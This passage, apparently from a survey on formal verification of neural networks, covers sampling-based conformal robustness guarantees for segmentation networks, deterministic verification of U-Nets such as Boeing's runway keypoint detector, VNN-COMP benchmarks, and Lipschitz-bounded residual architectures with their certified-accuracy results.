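The 99% probability in that example is an average over many possible samples. A single sample may by chance contain only low scores, which makes the ranges too narrow. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two numbers, coverage and confidence. VeriVITAL's tutorial sets both to 0.99.

Coverage of 0.99 means that a new random input from the chosen distribution has at least a 99% chance of producing outputs inside the ranges. Confidence of 0.99 means that if we repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, at least 99% of the repetitions would give ranges with this coverage.

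To see how many samples this takes, let B be the score that 99% of all inputs stay below. If the verifier uses the largest sampled score as its limit, the coverage is too low only when all m scores are below B. This happens with probability 0.99^m, which drops below 0.01 at m = 459. If the verifier uses the second-largest score, one sample may lie above B, and the condition becomes

0.99^m + m × 0.01 × 0.99^(m−1) ≤ 0.01.

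This requires 662 samples, regardless of how many layers, pixels or merges the network has. A stricter guarantee needs more samples, and Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 for a coverage and confidence of 0.999 each.

A bound with high coverage can still fail for some inputs, as the running example shows. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, then 1% of inputs lie below −0.98. A lower bound of −0.98 on y therefore has a coverage of exactly 99%, although the true minimum is −1. With this bound, a verifier would accept the property y > −0.99, which fails at x = −1.

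### Tighter ranges

The basic version can also give too wide a range. In the running example, the average of y is −0.25, and the range has to extend equally far on both sides of it. With a lower bound of −0.98, the upper bound is −0.25 + 0.73 = 0.48, even though y is never positive.

Hashemi and colleagues improve on this with the convex hull of the first group's outputs, the set of all their weighted averages. They replace each new output with the nearest point in the hull and use conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two. The final set is the hull enlarged by that bound. In the running example, the hull runs from nearly −1 to 0. Almost all new outputs fall inside it, where the difference is zero, so the final range is close to the exact one.

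A large segmentation network has millions of outputs, so finding the nearest point directly would take too long. The method first reduces the outputs to a smaller number of directions in which they vary most. The error from this reduction is part of the difference that conformal inference bounds, so it does not weaken the guarantee. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* describes an earlier version by the same group, which trained a separate model to imitate the network and could not handle attacks on so many pixels.

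Once the verifier has a range for every score, it labels each pixel. If the lowest possible score of one class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the pixel's class is certain, and the pixel is robust if this is the original class. Pixels without a certain class are labeled "unknown".

### Results on large networks

The table shows the four networks that Hashemi and colleagues tested. The basic version produced the Cityscapes result, and the hull method produced the others.

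| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Output size | Samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 × 1 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (retina scans) | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 × 1 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 × 12 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 × 19 | 921 | 0.99 | 3.5 min |

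All four designs contain merges. The U-Nets concatenate encoder and decoder channels, BiSeNet joins a branch for fine detail with one for context, and HRNetV2 repeatedly combines branches at several resolutions. The average times barely change with the size of the attack, since they depend mainly on how long the network takes to run once and on the number of samples.

Hashemi and colleagues report a confidence of 0.997 for all four. With 8,000 samples and 0.999 in place of 0.99, the formula above also gives 0.997 for the first three. For Cityscapes it gives 0.999, so the reported confidence is lower than it needs to be.

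The experiments used two attacks on CamVid and lung images. One adds a change of limited total size across the whole image, and the other darkens randomly chosen bright pixels. To test the ranges, BiSeNet was run on a million new random inputs for one CamVid image with about 41,500 darkened pixels. About three in a million outputs fell outside the ranges, well below the one in a thousand that the guarantee allows. The sampled outputs spanned 53% of the width of the ranges, so the ranges were still fairly conservative for random inputs.

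### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is an older statistical method that also needs only runs of the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and gives each pixel the class that appears most often. If that class appears with probability at least τ, then no change to the image smaller than

r = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

can alter the pixel's most frequent class. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169. The method abstains at pixels where no class reaches τ.

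Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted this method to segmentation in 2021 as SegCertify. Anani and colleagues reduced the number of abstentions in 2024 with AdaptiveCertify. Hashemi and colleagues compared both with their own basic version, using the same HRNetV2 model and the same radii. The table gives the percentage of pixels without a certificate.

| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Radius r | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal method |
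|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26 | 15 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22 | 18 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39 | 28 | 0.076 |

The apparent difference is enormous, but the certificates guarantee different things. Randomised smoothing covers every change within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could find. Its only uncertainty comes from estimating the class probabilities with a limited number of samples. However, its guarantee applies to the smoothed network, which is slower and has to classify noisy images. The conformal method's guarantee applies to the original network, but it covers only random changes and may fail for up to 1% of them. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ.

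The random changes are very mild at these radii. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values, and a random change of length 0.82 spreads over all of them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical value changes by less than a tenth of one brightness step. A network that keeps its answer under such noise is not necessarily robust, because an attacker could put the whole change of 0.82 into a single pixel. The conformal method's share of uncertified pixels also barely rises as the radius grows almost fivefold, which suggests that the random changes hardly test the network at any of these radii.

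### Failing inputs that sampling can miss

The gap between the effects of random and worst-case input changes grows with the number of inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of 3,072 values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, and each can change by up to ε. The sum can then change by up to 3,072ε. If the changes are random, independent and uniform, most of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only 32ε. A range of about 105ε on each side covers 99.9% of random inputs but is 29 times narrower than the true range. A sound verifier has to report the full 3,072ε, so the narrower ranges from sampling do not show that sampling is more precise.

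Hashemi and colleagues suggest extending their method to the worst of several input distributions, using robust conformal inference. This would protect against a poor choice of distribution, but a guarantee with coverage below 100% could still miss rare failing inputs. For example, if a network fails on one random input in 100,000, there is a 91% chance that 9,230 random samples will include no failures.

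Tumlin and colleagues built the sampling method into NNV and tested it on three of the 72 properties in the competition's 2023 benchmark for a small YOLO object detector. NNV accepted all three in about two minutes each, with coverage and confidence both set to 0.999. Sampling may not be needed for a network of this size, since α,β-CROWN proved most of the properties in the 2026 yolo benchmark with sound bounds.

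The sampling method returns an ordinary star set, so NNV can check it against a property with the same code as before. NNV also reports the same verdict, "UNSAT", which means that no counterexample exists if the method is sound. After sampling, the verdict means only that the star set contains no counterexample, and this set may omit the outputs of some inputs. Users therefore need to know which method produced a verdict.

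## U-Nets with concatenation: Boeing's runway detector and other attempts

Hashemi and colleagues used sampling because deterministic verification, which covers every input in the set, does not scale to large segmentation networks. Deterministic verification is feasible for smaller U-Nets. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a U-Net that Boeing had designed for landing an autonomous aircraft.

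### Sixteen points on a runway

Landing requires the aircraft's pose relative to the runway, given by three numbers for position and three for rotation. A camera fixed to the aircraft photographs the runway, and the system searches the image for 16 points with known real-world positions: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. A standard geometric method called Perspective-n-Point then computes the pose from where these points appear in the image. The method is sensitive to errors in locating the points.

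The U-Net predicts the locations of the 16 points. The system first shrinks each photograph from 4000 × 3096 pixels to a grey image of 112 × 112, or 12,544 values. The network has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear units. It produces one heatmap for each point, and the pixel with the highest value in that heatmap is the predicted location.

The property is that all 16 locations stay where they were for the original image. If H_i is the heatmap for point i and p_i the predicted pixel, this means

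H_i(p_i) − H_i(q) > 0 for every other pixel q.

This property compares different pixels within one heatmap, whereas the usual segmentation property compares different classes at one pixel. It consists of 12,543 inequalities per point, or 200,688 per image. It is strict, because moving one point by one pixel violates it, but it does not require the original prediction to be correct.

Kouvaros and colleagues considered three kinds of change to the image. White noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number α to all pixels, and a contrast change multiplies all of them by the same number.

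### Rebuilding VENUS for graphs

VENUS, the verifier they used, is complete and uses branch and bound. When the search tree reaches a size set by the user, VENUS passes the unresolved cases to Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed integer linear programs. The original version accepted only fully connected networks without skip connections. Extending it to arbitrary computation graphs required "a complete overhaul", because both the bounds and the integer programs had to change.

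In the new version, each layer is a function of the concatenated outputs of its predecessors, which also covers residual additions.

A tiny U-Net illustrates what the bounding method has to do. Let two pixels x_1 and x_2 lie between −1 and 1. The encoder computes e_1 = ReLU(x_1) and e_2 = ReLU(x_2), and max pooling reduces them to m = max(e_1, e_2). The decoder copies m back to both pixels, concatenates it with the encoder's values and gives the first pixel the score

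s = e_1 − m.

The score is never positive, because m is at least e_1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

A backward pass starts with the coefficient 1 for e_1, which it sends along the skip connection, and −1 for m, which it sends through the decoder. At the pooling layer, it can use the bound m ≥ e_1 to replace −m with −e_1. The two coefficients of e_1 then cancel, which proves s ≤ 0. The verifier must store the first coefficient until the second reaches e_1, and in a real U-Net the outermost skip connection spans almost the whole network.

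The choice of bound at the pooling layer also matters, because the equally valid bound m ≥ e_2 gives only s ≤ e_1 − e_2, which can reach 1. Average pooling would avoid this choice, since s would then be exactly (e_1 − e_2)/2.

The integer program needs a different change. The usual encoding of r = ReLU(x), with x between l and u, adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ x, r ≥ 0, r ≤ x − l(1 − δ) and r ≤ uδ.

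Setting δ to 1 forces r = x, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. In the running example, the solver checks both cases and finds the exact range, −1 to 0.

The constraints for a merge must also include variables from much earlier layers, so the program that writes them has to look up the variables of every layer that feeds into the merge. The solver needs no change, because it accepts constraints on any variables.

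### Cheap bounds first

The encoding needs the bounds l and u for every ReLU, and tighter bounds make the integer program easier to solve. Sometimes the bounds alone are enough to prove the property. VENUS normally computes the bounds with DeepPoly's backward passes, which take too long for 1.6 million units. Writing one bound for each unit in terms of all 12,544 pixels would require about 20 billion coefficients, or 80 gigabytes at four bytes each.

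Kouvaros and colleagues therefore added two faster methods to run first, interval bound propagation and a symbolic bound propagation that resembles auto_LiRPA's forward mode. As in GPUPoly and Luna, only the ReLUs that these methods cannot prove stable need backward passes.

Suppose three ReLUs take the inputs y − 1.5, y − 0.7 and y − 0.3, where y is the output of the running example. Interval bounds give y ≤ 1, so the first ReLU is always off. A symbolic method with parallel lines gives y ≤ 0.5, so the second is always off too. Only the third needs a backward pass, which gives y ≤ 0 with α = 1, so it is also always off.

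### Proofs and counterexamples for 20 images

Kouvaros and colleagues chose 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each property. They used a 12-core desktop processor with 128 GB of memory and a GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card.

| Change | Size | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
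| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

(The contrast ranges are presumably deviations from a factor of 1, since multiplying by a number close to 0 would turn the image black.)

VENUS settled all 120 brightness and contrast problems. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the widest brightness range covers about 13 brightness steps of an ordinary image file in each direction, which is enough to be useful in practice.

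The white-noise proofs are much weaker. A radius of 10⁻⁸ is about 400,000 times smaller than one brightness step. In single precision, the nearest number to any pixel value above 0.125 is more than 10⁻⁸ away, so most pixels could not change. VENUS proved nothing at the next radius tested, which is 100,000 times larger. The results do not show where between these two radii VENUS stops being able to prove robustness.

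At 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, eight images have real counterexamples, so a better verifier could have proved at most 12. For two images, even shifting every pixel's brightness by the same amount, at most an eighth of a step, moves at least one point. In such images, two neighbouring pixels in a heatmap may have almost equal values, so a tiny change reverses which is higher.

Kouvaros and colleagues observe that people often cannot tell the counterexamples from the original images. They expect the network to introduce errors into the pose estimates, but they do not report how far the points moved or how much the computed pose changed. One pixel of the small image covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the photograph, so even a one-pixel move could matter.

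### One free number or 12,544

A brightness change has one free parameter and white noise has 12,544, which affects the bounds from the first layer on. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution kernel with weight 8 at the centre and −1 at the eight positions around it responds to edges and spots. White noise can change its output by up to (8 + 8)ε = 16ε in either direction. A brightness change does not alter the output, except at the border of the image, because the weights add up to zero. Narrower ranges make fewer ReLUs unstable.

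Varying only α also leaves fewer cases to check. The input of each ReLU in the first layer is then a linear function of α, which crosses zero at most once, so ten such ReLUs divide the range of α into at most 11 intervals with different on/off patterns. With ten or more free inputs, all 1,024 patterns may occur. ReLUs in later layers can switch more often, but a single free number still allows far fewer patterns than thousands of free pixels.

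This helps a verifier only if the problem it is given specifies that all the pixels change together. One way to specify this is to add a linear layer before the network to compute the image from α. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) includes a benchmark that does this for brightness changes that vary across the image and are described by 16 free numbers. The developers of the verifier VeriNet proposed it. The classifier after this layer is a chain with eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 units. α,β-CROWN proved 69 of the properties and found one counterexample.

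Kouvaros and colleagues also tested white noise restricted to patches around the 16 points, to imitate scenes in which only parts of the runway are hard to see. With patches of size 2 and a radius of 0.01, VENUS proved all the images robust. With patches of size 64, it proved none. When the noise covered the whole image, it proved none even at a radius of 0.001. If size 2 means 2 × 2 pixels, the noise could change at most 64 pixels with the small patches, while a single patch of size 64 can cover a third of the image.

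All these tests used the same network with the same concatenations, so the merges alone cannot explain why white noise on the whole image is so much harder to verify. The difference comes from how many pixels can change and by how much. Kouvaros and colleagues also consider the size of the network and of its input and output the biggest challenge. They think skip connections, concatenations and transposed convolutions mainly reduce the number of verifiers that can run the network.

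Merges may still make verification harder at larger radii. If the input in the running example lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the ReLU is stable and a backward pass finds y = 0 exactly, despite the merge. The bounds become loose only when the input range includes zero, which happens more often at larger radii.

Where verification cannot scale, Kouvaros and colleagues suggest combining it with lighter checks that monitor the network while it runs. These checks can warn of unusual behaviour during a landing, but they do not prove in advance that the network is robust.

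### The Carvana benchmark

The verification competition included a U-Net benchmark in 2022. Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma of the Chinese car maker Changan proposed it because most benchmarks covered image classification, while a self-driving car also needs object detection and segmentation. In a workshop paper, *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, Luo, Ma and Han (2023) added a benchmark for object detection with changes confined to a patch of the image, which they consider more realistic.

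The Carvana benchmark uses two simplified U-Nets that separate a car from the background in photographs reduced to 31 × 47 pixels. According to Müller and colleagues, the first has four convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The second adds one average pooling layer and one transposed convolution to enlarge the image again. They mention no concatenation, so success on the benchmark is weak evidence that a tool can handle the skip connections of an ordinary U-Net. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe the networks as complex U-Nets with average pooling and softmax.

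The networks do need one link that bypasses the convolutions. Their input has three colour channels and a fourth channel with a mask that marks the car. The only output is the number of pixels where the network's prediction agrees with this mask, so the mask has to reach the end of the network. This link should cause no dependency loss, because the mask appears to stay fixed. Müller and colleagues put the number of inputs that can vary at about 4,300, which matches the three colour channels alone (31 × 47 × 3 = 4,371).

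The property requires more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels, about 90%, to agree with the mask for every change of up to 1/255 or 3/255 per pixel. An image that starts with 1,440 correct pixels could lose 125 of them and still pass. A verifier can prove the property by finding 1,315 pixels that are individually robust, but this method may fail to prove a property that is true. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, one pixel might be correct when x > −0.5 and another when x < 0.5. Each can fail, so neither counts as robust, although at least one of them is always correct.

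Only three of the 11 tools in the 2022 competition solved any of the 72 problems within the limit of 300 seconds per problem. No tool found a counterexample.

| Tool | Proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 |
| MN-BaB | 19 |
| VeriNet | 3 |

Speed explains part of the difference. VeriNet's three proofs each took between 257 and 272 seconds, close to the time limit. On one of these problems, VeriNet took 264 seconds, MN-BaB 28 and α,β-CROWN 2.3. VeriNet's and MN-BaB's developers mention residual connections among the supported features, but not concatenation.

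The organisers ran the benchmark again in 2023 without counting it towards the scores. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists only α,β-CROWN, which again proved 39 properties. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the competitions had included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. The 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 include no segmentation network, and neither MN-BaB nor VeriNet competed that year.

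The scoring rewards tools that support many kinds of network, but Brix and colleagues suspect that the work of supporting so many kinds discourages new teams.

### A U-Net for kidney scans

Stuart and Duggirala, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, used star sets to verify a three-dimensional U-Net with real concatenations. The network labels each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, as kidney or background. The researchers trained it on 30 cases from a public collection of scans and left out the pooling layers for simplicity.

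They tested three kinds of change. Darkening affects all voxels above a brightness threshold. As Stuart and Duggirala describe it, a voxel of brightness 200 ends up between 0 and 1, so the change is large even though the range is narrow. A patch change replaces a small cube of voxels with values between 100 and 102. The third change imitates beam hardening, in which X-rays passing through tissue make the centre of a scan too dark. One variable controls how much darker the centre becomes, and the change fades towards the edges.

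None of these sets contains the original scan, so the verifier can prove that a voxel changes class for every image in a set. Stuart and Duggirala divide the number of such voxels by the number of kidney voxels and call the ratio fragility. The table shows some results for one scan.

| Change | Free numbers at the start | Variables at the end | Voxels that always change class | Undecided voxels | Time |
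|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening above 240 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 44 min |
| Darkening above 180 | 6 | 502 | 5 | 1 | 4 h 22 min |
| Darkening above 128 | 50 | 1,016 | 41 | 1 | 35 h 20 min |
| Patch, side 1 | 1 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 45 min |
| Patch, side 3 | 3 | 613 | 26 | 3 | 17 h 38 min |
| Beam hardening | 1 | 821 | 18 | 1 | 18 h 1 min |

Beam hardening is slow to verify even though only one number varies. In this test, the centre of one slice darkens by 50 to 51 brightness units. The change affects many voxels and makes hundreds of ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a variable. When Stuart and Duggirala widened the range to 50–150 units and changed more slices, the program ran out of memory on all three scans they tested.

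Their method never splits its single star, so it doesn't fully exploit the fact that only one number varies. A verifier could cut that number's range into short pieces, each with fewer unstable ReLUs, and analyse them one at a time. Halving the range of one number gives two pieces, whereas halving the range of each of 12,544 pixels gives 2^12,544.

The bounds were tight enough that, despite the concatenations, at most three of the 32,768 voxels remained undecided in every run that finished. Time and memory limited the analysis. The method solves two linear programs per ReLU, or about 920,000 for the whole network, and these programs grow with the number of variables. Solving the programs in parallel on the processor and moving the linear layers to a graphics card made the analysis about 11 times faster.

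In the three beam-hardening runs that finished, the network's fragility was 11%, 19% and 33%, although the change affected only one of the 32 slices. Some of the misclassified voxels were in other slices.

Stuart and Duggirala could not run α,β-CROWN on this network, and the tool's developers confirmed they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. The competition's file format also could not describe many voxels that depend on one shared number. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, supports linear constraints, which should make this possible.

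A clinical scan can have 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, 4,096 times as many as the scans in these tests. Stuart and Duggirala estimate that their method would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient to handle a scan of that size.

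## Residual and concatenation layers with a built-in sensitivity limit

Stuart and Duggirala's analysis of one small scan could take days. Another approach is to build the network from layers that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. One ordinary run of the network is then enough to certify its answer.

The limit is a Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Distance here is Euclidean. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known L gives a certificate. If an image moves by a distance r, the vector of class scores moves by at most Lr. An attacker closes the gap between two scores fastest by lowering one by s and raising the other by s. This reduces the gap by 2s and moves the vector by √2·s, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·Lr. If the margin is the gap between the highest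 score and the next, the answer cannot change within a radius of

margin/(√2·L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 0.707.

In a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers with constants of 1 give an L of at most 1. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

### Two rules for merges

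Suppose two branches have Lipschitz constants L_a and L_b. When the input moves by r, their outputs move by at most L_a·r and L_b·r. In the worst case, both changes point in the same direction and their lengths add, so the sum of the branches has a constant of at most L_a + L_b. In a concatenation, the changes occupy separate entries, so their squared lengths add and the constant is at most √(L_a² + L_b²). Without more information about the branches, neither bound can be tightened, because x + x stretches distances by a factor of exactly 2 and [x; x] by exactly √2.

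A skip connection has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a residual block x + F(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L_F. If L_F = 1, every block doubles the bound, and ten blocks give 2¹⁰ = 1024. With a margin of 1, the certified radius falls from 0.707 to 0.0007. In a dense block whose layers have constants of 1, each layer doubles the square of the bound, so ten layers give a bound of √1024 = 32 for the concatenated output.

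The sum rule can be very loose. The running example, y = x − ReLU(x), has slope 1 for negative x and slope 0 for positive x, so its constant is 1, but the rule gives 2. Ten copies in a row still have a constant of 1, but the rule gives a bound of 1024. This is another form of dependency loss, because the rule doesn't account for the second branch cancelling part of the first.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that the bound is also loose in large networks. It is tight only if the changes in the two branches point in the same direction, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. If the two changes were always equal in length and at right angles, one block would stretch distances by a factor of √2 and ten blocks by a factor of 32. But a certificate cannot rely on this, because it must hold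 for the worst input.

### Averaging the branches

The simplest way to limit a residual layer's sensitivity is to average its branches. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then (x + F(x))/2 has a constant of at most 1, and so does any other weighted average of x and F(x). Dividing the concatenation of two such branches by √2 also keeps the constant at most 1.

Averaging alone does not enlarge the certified radius of a trained network. Halving the output of all ten blocks, and rescaling the layers to match, lowers the bound on L from 1024 to 1 but also lowers the margin from 1 to 1/1024, so the radius is still 0.0007. Averaging helps during training, where L stays fixed and the network can improve its certificates only by increasing its margins.

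Equal weights also defeat the original purpose of a residual block, which was to make it easy for a block to pass its input through unchanged. If F(x) = 0, an averaged block halves its input, and ten blocks shrink it by a factor of 1024. Learned weights such as wx + (1 − w)F(x), with w between 0 and 1, avoid this, since a block with w close to 1 leaves its input almost unchanged. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes an ImageNet classifier with a learned mix of this general kind, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below.

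### Convex potential layers

A better repair is to design F so that it always works against the skip connection. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the convex potential layer,

x − (2/‖W‖²)Wσ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is the ReLU. The second branch has a constant of up to 2, so the sum rule would allow the layer to stretch distances by 3. In fact it never stretches them at all.

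With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The running example subtracts half as much and also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the layer added 2ReLU(x) instead of subtracting it, the slope for positive x would be 3.

The general proof compares two inputs whose difference is d. Let p = Wᵀd be the difference between the inputs of the ReLUs, and let s be the difference between their outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so every s_i lies between 0 and p_i. This means that s_i² ≤ s_i·p_i, and adding up over all units gives ‖s‖² ≤ sᵀp. If the layer uses a step size h in place of 2/‖W‖², the two outputs differ by d − hWs, and

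‖d − hWs‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h·sᵀp + h²‖Ws‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖².

The last term cannot increase the distance as long as the step size h is between 0 and 2/‖W‖². The convex potential layer uses the largest allowed value, h = 2/‖W‖².

Meunier and colleagues reached the same result by treating a residual network as a sequence of small steps through time. The term Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function called the potential, which is ReLU(x)²/2 in the running example. Two points that both move downhill on this function do not move apart unless a step is so long that it overshoots.

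The proof requires the same matrix W on both sides of the ReLU, so the layer is less flexible than an ordinary block with two separate matrices. Its output must also be the same size as its input. To change the number of channels, Meunier and colleagues add channels of zeros or drop existing ones, neither of which increases distances.

The guarantee also depends on ‖W‖. The program estimates it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ. It runs one iteration per training step and 100 before certification. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true value from below. If the true norm is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the step size becomes 2/0.81, or about 2.47. The slope for positive inputs is then −1.47, so the layer stretches distances and the certified radius is too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above and avoids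 this error.

### Semidefinite bounds for a trained residual block

The inequality s_i(p_i − s_i) ≥ 0 can also help bound the sensitivity of a network without a built-in limit. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) explains that the product of the layers' norms is a conservative bound because it uses only the fact that a ReLU never stretches distances. The inequality also captures the fact that a ReLU's output never moves in the opposite direction to its input.

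LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, uses this extra information. In the running example, p = d and the output changes by d − s, so

(d − s)² = d² − 2s(d − s) − s².

Both terms subtracted from d² are non-negative, so the constant is at most 1. For a larger network, LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative number (2 in this example) and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable L. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must define a quadratic expression that is never negative.

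Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, describes how to include a residual block in a related semidefinite method for verifying safety properties. The method places the outputs of all layers in one long vector **x** and writes the whole network as

B**x** = σ(A**x** + b),

where B selects the output of each ReLU layer. In a residual block, x_{k+1} = σ(W_k x_k + b_k) + x_k. Moving x_k to the left-hand side gives

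x_{k+1} − x_k = σ(W_k x_k + b_k),

so B now has to select a difference between two layers instead of a single layer. The parts of the condition that describe the input set and the property stay the same.

Network size is the main obstacle, because the matrix has a row and a column for every unit. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet of Wong and colleagues, which has 107,496 hidden units, the matrix would have more than 11 billion entries. At eight bytes each, they would take up about 92 gigabytes before the solver starts.

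### SDP-based layers

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid the solver by finding solutions to a semidefinite condition with pen and paper. They prove that

x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b)

never stretches distances if T is an invertible diagonal matrix and T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀ(T − WᵀW)v ≥ 0 for every vector v. Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖W‖² gives the convex potential layer. Other choices give each unit its own step size.

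Separate step sizes help when the units have very different weights. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, and b = 0. The convex potential layer must use the step 2/100 for both units, so the first output is x_1 − 0.02ReLU(x_1), which is almost linear. With T = diag(1, 100), the layer computes −|x_1| and −|x_2|, so the slope of each output changes from 1 to −1, the largest change the limit allows.

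For general weights, Araujo and colleagues use

T_ii = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij|·q_j/q_i,

where the q values are positive numbers that the network learns along with W. They call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL. The formula needs no power iteration, so the program cannot stop too early and underestimate a norm.

In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues added a notice that an implementation problem had made their original figures inaccurate, and thanked Kai Hu, the first author of the ImageNet paper above, for reporting it. The problem did not affect the theorem. The largest SLL network's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 is 65.8% in the original table and 64.8% in a later comparison.

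### LiResNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues removed the nonlinear step from the branch. Their LiResNet block computes x + Wx, where W is a convolution, and applies the activation function after the addition. Since x + Wx = (I + W)x, the block is a single convolution whose norm the program can estimate directly. With W = −0.5, for example, the sum rule gives a bound of 1.5, but the block multiplies every distance by 0.5.

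A chain of convolutions and activations can compute everything that a network of such blocks can. The advantage of the blocks is again in training, where the skip connection helps gradients pass through many layers. On CIFAR-100, adding layers improved verified accuracy for LiResNet but not for three earlier designs based on distance-preserving convolutions.

LiResNet includes the current bound on L in its training loss rather than fixing L at 1. The loss raises each wrong class's score by the most that class could gain within the target radius, and training pushes the correct class's score above these raised scores. Earlier losses did this only for the strongest competing class. With many classes, the strongest competitor often changes between passes through the training data, so one pass could undo progress made in the previous one.

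LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on full ImageNet, with a verified accuracy of 35.0% at 36/255. Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried their linear block in transformers, where it tightened the bound at the skip connections. But standard self-attention, which lets a transformer compare parts of its input, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and none of the replacements they tried for it gave competitive results.

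### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies its input x by matrices of the form I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. The result is x minus a linear term, similar in form to a LiResNet block, but this multiplication preserves all distances exactly.

LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best results so far and contains no skip connections. Each block mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and shifts some channels by one pixel so that neighbouring positions can interact. It then replaces some values with their absolute values. No step increases the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

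The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report. The last network was also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Verified at 36/255 | Verified at 72/255 | Verified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
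| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
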